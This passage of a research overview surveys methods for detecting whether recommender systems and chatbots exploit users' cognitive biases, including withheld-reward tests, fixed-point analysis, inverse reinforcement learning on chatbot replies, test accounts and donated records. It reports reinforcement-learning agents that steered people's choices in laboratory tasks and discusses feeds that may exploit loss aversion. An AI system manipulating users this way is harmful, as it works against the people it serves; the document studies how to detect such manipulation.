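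The first investor's bias does little damage, because the better newsletter still looks better to her. If u were 0.3 and v were 0.8, the newsletters would seem to succeed 55% and 65% of the time, and she would come to prefer the second, which is worse. Her choices would then match those of an unbiased person for whom the second newsletter really was better. A log of choices therefore can't show whether someone has a harmless bias, a harmful one, or good judgement.

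In the simulations, an observer that saw the real payoffs as well as the choices could tell the two kinds of user apart, while standard classifiers given only the choices were right 50% of the time. A broker knows whether each trade made money, so it can look for this kind of bias despite the theorem. The theorem is a bigger obstacle for a video app, which has no comparable record of outcomes.

### Withholding rewards

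Confirmation bias filters out more bad news as the user becomes more confident. Biechy and colleagues use this to design a test in which the observer picks an option the user already trusts and makes it fail repeatedly. An unbiased user loses confidence in the option and switches, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it.

Suppose both users expect the option to succeed five times in six, as if they had seen five successes and one failure. After 16 forced failures, the unbiased user expects a success rate of 5/22, or 23%. A user who registered all 16 as successes expects 21/22, or 95%. If the alternatives seem to work about a third of the time, the next choice will usually show which user is biased.

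The test comes in two versions. In the forced version, the observer also makes the user keep choosing the option. In the gentler one, the user chooses freely and the observer withholds the reward only when the user picks that option. Simulations with a strong bias gave these costs:

| Accuracy of the test | Forced: rounds | Forced: failures for an unbiased user | Gentler: rounds | Gentler: failures for an unbiased user |
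|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 11.2 | 11.2 | 16.6 | 8.1 |
| 95% | 16.1 | 16.1 | 27.0 | 9.6 |

The test can't detect a static bias when v is zero, because an investor who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure will respond to forced failures just as an unbiased person would. It might also fail on the investor in the first example. She would register a fifth of the forced failures as successes and an unbiased person would register none, but both would probably drop the newsletter. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would identify a bias like hers. Their impossibility proof covers only static biases, so they also leave open whether choices alone can reveal confirmation bias.

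The researchers consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for a real product, and they want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. A broker that hid a customer's profits to see how she reacted would be deceiving her about her own money. A more acceptable version would use a low-stakes game with volunteers who had agreed to it. No human has taken the test yet, and some people who stay loyal after a run of failures may have good reasons. A positive result would also not show whether an app was exploiting the bias.

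### Drift in a user's choices

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that looks for signs of steering in the log. It fits a four-unit recurrent network to each person's choices and rewards. The theorem about choices alone does not rule this method out, because the log also includes rewards.

The analysis relies on fixed points, which Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, explain for a choice between two options. The person's current preference is

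L = log(probability of the first option / probability of the second)

Each outcome moves L up or down. A fixed point is a value of L that a given outcome leaves unchanged. If it is stable, the person's preference settles there when the outcome repeats. George and colleagues extract the fixed point for choosing a particular option and getting no reward, compare it with the normal range, and flag users who have drifted outside that range.

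They tested this on two laboratory tasks in which reinforcement-learning agents had steered people. One task was a choice between two options, and the other required people to hold back a response. In the choice task, the no-reward fixed point moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to 1.11 under the agent, which corresponds to a rise from 44% to 75% in the chance of picking the same option. Repeated unrewarded choices would normally leave people close to indifferent, but under the agent's schedule they left people with a clear preference.

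George and colleagues call their framework deployable. The shift was highly significant, but a difference between groups does not show how often the method would flag someone who had not been steered. Auditors also need unsteered users to establish a normal range, and a platform that optimises every user's feed has none. A long-running holdout group could provide that range if the company kept one. Even then, an investor's fixed point might move because of a market crash rather than steering.

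The method also needs a lot of data about each person. Ji-An and colleagues found that tiny networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices per animal before they predicted behaviour better than standard models. Using data from other animals reduced this to 350 in one task. An investor who received three alerts a day would take about four months to produce 350 responses and almost three years to produce 3,000.

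The fitted networks also predicted who would be easy to steer. A person's fixed point before any steering correlated with susceptibility at −0.60, and the 36% of people who resisted had started out nearly indifferent. A company could use these predictions to protect susceptible customers or to target them.

### Working backwards from a chatbot's replies

An auditor can also model the system's behaviour instead of the user's. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward that would best explain a series of actions. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to about 47,000 messages from conversations with Replika, Character.AI and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Users had donated the Replika and Character.AI transcripts. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a study in which 110 people talked to the chatbot weekly for four weeks.

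The researchers sorted users' messages into five states, such as distress or a statement of belief, and the chatbots' replies into seven kinds, such as advice, follow-up questions or agreement. They then estimated a reward for each kind of reply in each state. The probability of reply a in state s is proportional to

exp Q(s, a)

where Q is the estimated long-run value of giving that reply, allowing for how users tend to respond. The output is a table of these probabilities for each chatbot, which an auditor can compare between products or over time.

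A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the replies. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.70 and 0.59 against two of the researchers, who scored 0.66 against each other. But it found only 31% to 46% of the replies that the researchers had marked as agreeing with a user's belief, which are the ones an auditor would care most about when looking for exploitation of confirmation bias.

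Chu and colleagues also compared the inferred policies with simple counts of replies. The most likely reply under the policy was also the most common one in all five states for GPT-4.1, four for Replika and three for Character.AI. On held-out conversations, the method predicted replies about as well as smoothed counts overall, and better in rare states that matter for safety. Careful counting could therefore reveal most of what the method does.

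The GPT-4.1 chatbot showed the clearest change over time. When users expressed distress with no outside cause, the probability that it asked a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week. Replies that set boundaries, pushed back or referred users elsewhere became more common, though few of them challenged what the user had said. This may be poor support for someone in distress, but it doesn't look like an attempt to keep them talking, since follow-up questions would encourage them to reply.

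Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover the objective a company trained for. The reward it estimates reflects the combined effect of the model, its instructions and its safety layers. Detecting exploitation would require linking types of reply to how long users stayed and how they fared afterwards.

### Flagging text that triggers biases

Other tools examine the message itself. *Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) presents a browser extension that looks for 14 kinds of wording in posts and news articles. Each is a known propaganda technique that the researchers matched to a bias. For example, they matched loaded language to the tendency to judge by feeling, and repetition to the tendency to believe familiar claims. The extension highlights the wording, explains the bias and offers a neutral rewrite that the user can undo. Some versions run entirely on the user's computer,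 so the text never leaves it.

Kang and colleagues tested the detector on 75 news articles that people had labelled for propaganda. With the prompt used in the extension, its precision was 0.626, so about 63% of the techniques it reported in an article were present. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of techniques found, was 0.533. Together these figures imply that it found about 46% of the techniques. A simpler prompt raised the F1 score to 0.581, but the researchers preferred a version with fewer false alarms because users soon stop trusting a tool that raises them often.

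The labels identify propaganda, but nobody has checked whether the flagged passages trigger the matching biases in readers. Kang and colleagues say that no benchmark for this exists. The extension would also struggle to detect designs that exploit biases through the selection of messages rather than their wording. For example, "Down 1.8% today" contains no loaded language, but an app could exploit an investor's loss aversion by sending her mostly messages like this.

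### Test accounts

Researchers can study how a system selects content by opening accounts, making them behave in a set way and recording what the system shows them. Unlike the previous methods, this lets researchers change what the system receives without experimenting on its users.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, audited TikTok's mobile app. They built accounts that watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then cloned them by replaying the data the app had sent to TikTok. The clones had identical histories, so any difference between their later feeds came from what they did next or from chance. Some clones skipped every video. Others watched videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested". After 200 videos, some clones of each type went back to watching videos on the topic.

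Both signals reduced the amount of content on the topic, and "Not Interested" usually worked better than skipping. This is evidence in TikTok's favour, since the feed responded to the rejections even though the accounts had watched the videos before rejecting them. However, the button is hidden in the sharing menu or behind a long press, so many users may not know about it. When accounts started watching the topic again, it came to dominate many of their feeds, though this happened less often with sports betting than with cooking or fitness. The viewing record would look the same for someone who had changed their mind about cooking videos as for someone who was failing to stay away from gambling.

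Each phase of the experiment was short. The median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day, according to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), so 200 videos are little more than two days of use.

Simple scripts make unrealistic users. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, instead had a language model decide how each account would respond to each post. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election, based on 14 invented people with different backgrounds and politics. Accounts for the same person followed the same instructions, but some displayed a different age, gender or location. If π is the way an account behaves and s is what its profile displays, the effect of changing the profile from s₀ to s₁ is

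E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where Y is some feature of the feed, such as the share of toxic posts. Averaged over all 14 people, changing the profile had little effect. For particular people it did have effects, but in different directions, which an average would hide. The personalised feed also contained more toxic and polarising posts than the chronological one.

An audit for exploitation could give two test accounts the same profile and vary only their behaviour. One account might pause over news of falling shares while the other spent equal time on all financial news. If the first account's feed filled with falling shares, the auditor would know that the system responds to a pattern typical of a loss-averse investor. The auditor still wouldn't know whether real investors were worse off, because test accounts can't show whether the feed leads people to lose savings or act against their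 considered wishes.

Results from test accounts can also go out of date quickly. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months repeating earlier audits. One had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but in the new tests watch time had the strongest effect. Changing how they measured personalisation could also completely change the findings. Account data the researchers requested under European privacy law suggested that TikTok's recommender may have ignored some of the likes and follows. Without that check, they could have mistaken a failure of their method for a property of the algorithm.

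Platforms also ban accounts they recognise as automated. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, adds that new accounts with a single interest may not show how the system treats someone with a long history and many interests.

### Donated records

Under European privacy law, users can request their activity history from a platform and pass it on to researchers. Mosnar and colleagues describe an earlier TikTok study by Vombatkere and colleagues, which combined donated records with test accounts and found that only 30% to 50% of recommended videos reflected the user's interests and past activity.

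Donated records show what people saw and did, but donors choose to take part and may leave out what embarrasses them. Researchers also can't replay a donor's week with a different feed. If a donor watched more gambling videos each month, the record alone can't show whether the feed changed her habits or responded to them. Researchers could copy part of a donor's history into test accounts and then vary what the accounts do next, as the YouTube audit with counterfactual bots did. A survey of the same donors could add information missing from both the records and the test accounts, such as which videos they regretted watching.

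### Who can run which audit

The choice of method depends largely on what data an auditor can get.

| Method | What it requires | Who could run it | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld rewards | Control over outcomes, and consent | Platforms, or researchers using a game | Simulated users |
| Drift in fixed points | Long logs of choices and rewards, and an unsteered comparison group | Platforms, or regulators with access to their logs | Two laboratory tasks |
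| Inferred chatbot policies | Whole conversations | Platforms, or researchers with donated chats | Replika, Character.AI and a study chatbot based on GPT-4.1 |
| Text flags | The text on the screen | Anyone, including users | Labelled news articles |
| Test accounts | Accounts that the platform does not block | Researchers and regulators | Live feeds on TikTok and X |
| Donated records | Users' data and consent | Researchers, or users with their own data | TikTok users' histories |

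A platform has by far the most data. It can link records of what it showed users to what they did next and, if it is a broker, to what they gained or lost. It can also compare users with a holdout group. An outside auditor has to assemble a small part of this data from several sources.

Regulators can require more from companies than other outsiders can. The EU's Digital Services Act provides for audits of very large platforms, and a regulator could use test accounts to check a company's description of its own system. If a company promised to stop promoting a kind of content, the regulator could run the same test accounts before and after the change. Mosnar and colleagues argue that audits must be repeatable for this to work, and that auditors should run them continuously, because otherwise a change in what people post could look like a change in the algorithm.

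Researchers can also query the research interfaces that some platforms provide. These help researchers study what is on a platform, but Mosnar and colleagues point out that they can't reveal how its algorithm behaves. They also may not return everything users saw. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what test accounts had seen on TikTok and Instagram with what the interfaces returned weeks or months later, when some posts were no longer available.

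Users can do the least to detect exploitation, but some checks need only their own data. The imagined investor could count how many of her alerts reported falls, then look up how often her shares had fallen. If 65% of the alerts reported falls in months when her shares rose as often as they fell, the app was selecting bad news for her. To find out whether that news had made her sell, and what her savings would be worth if it hadn't, she would need records from similar customers who had received different alerts.
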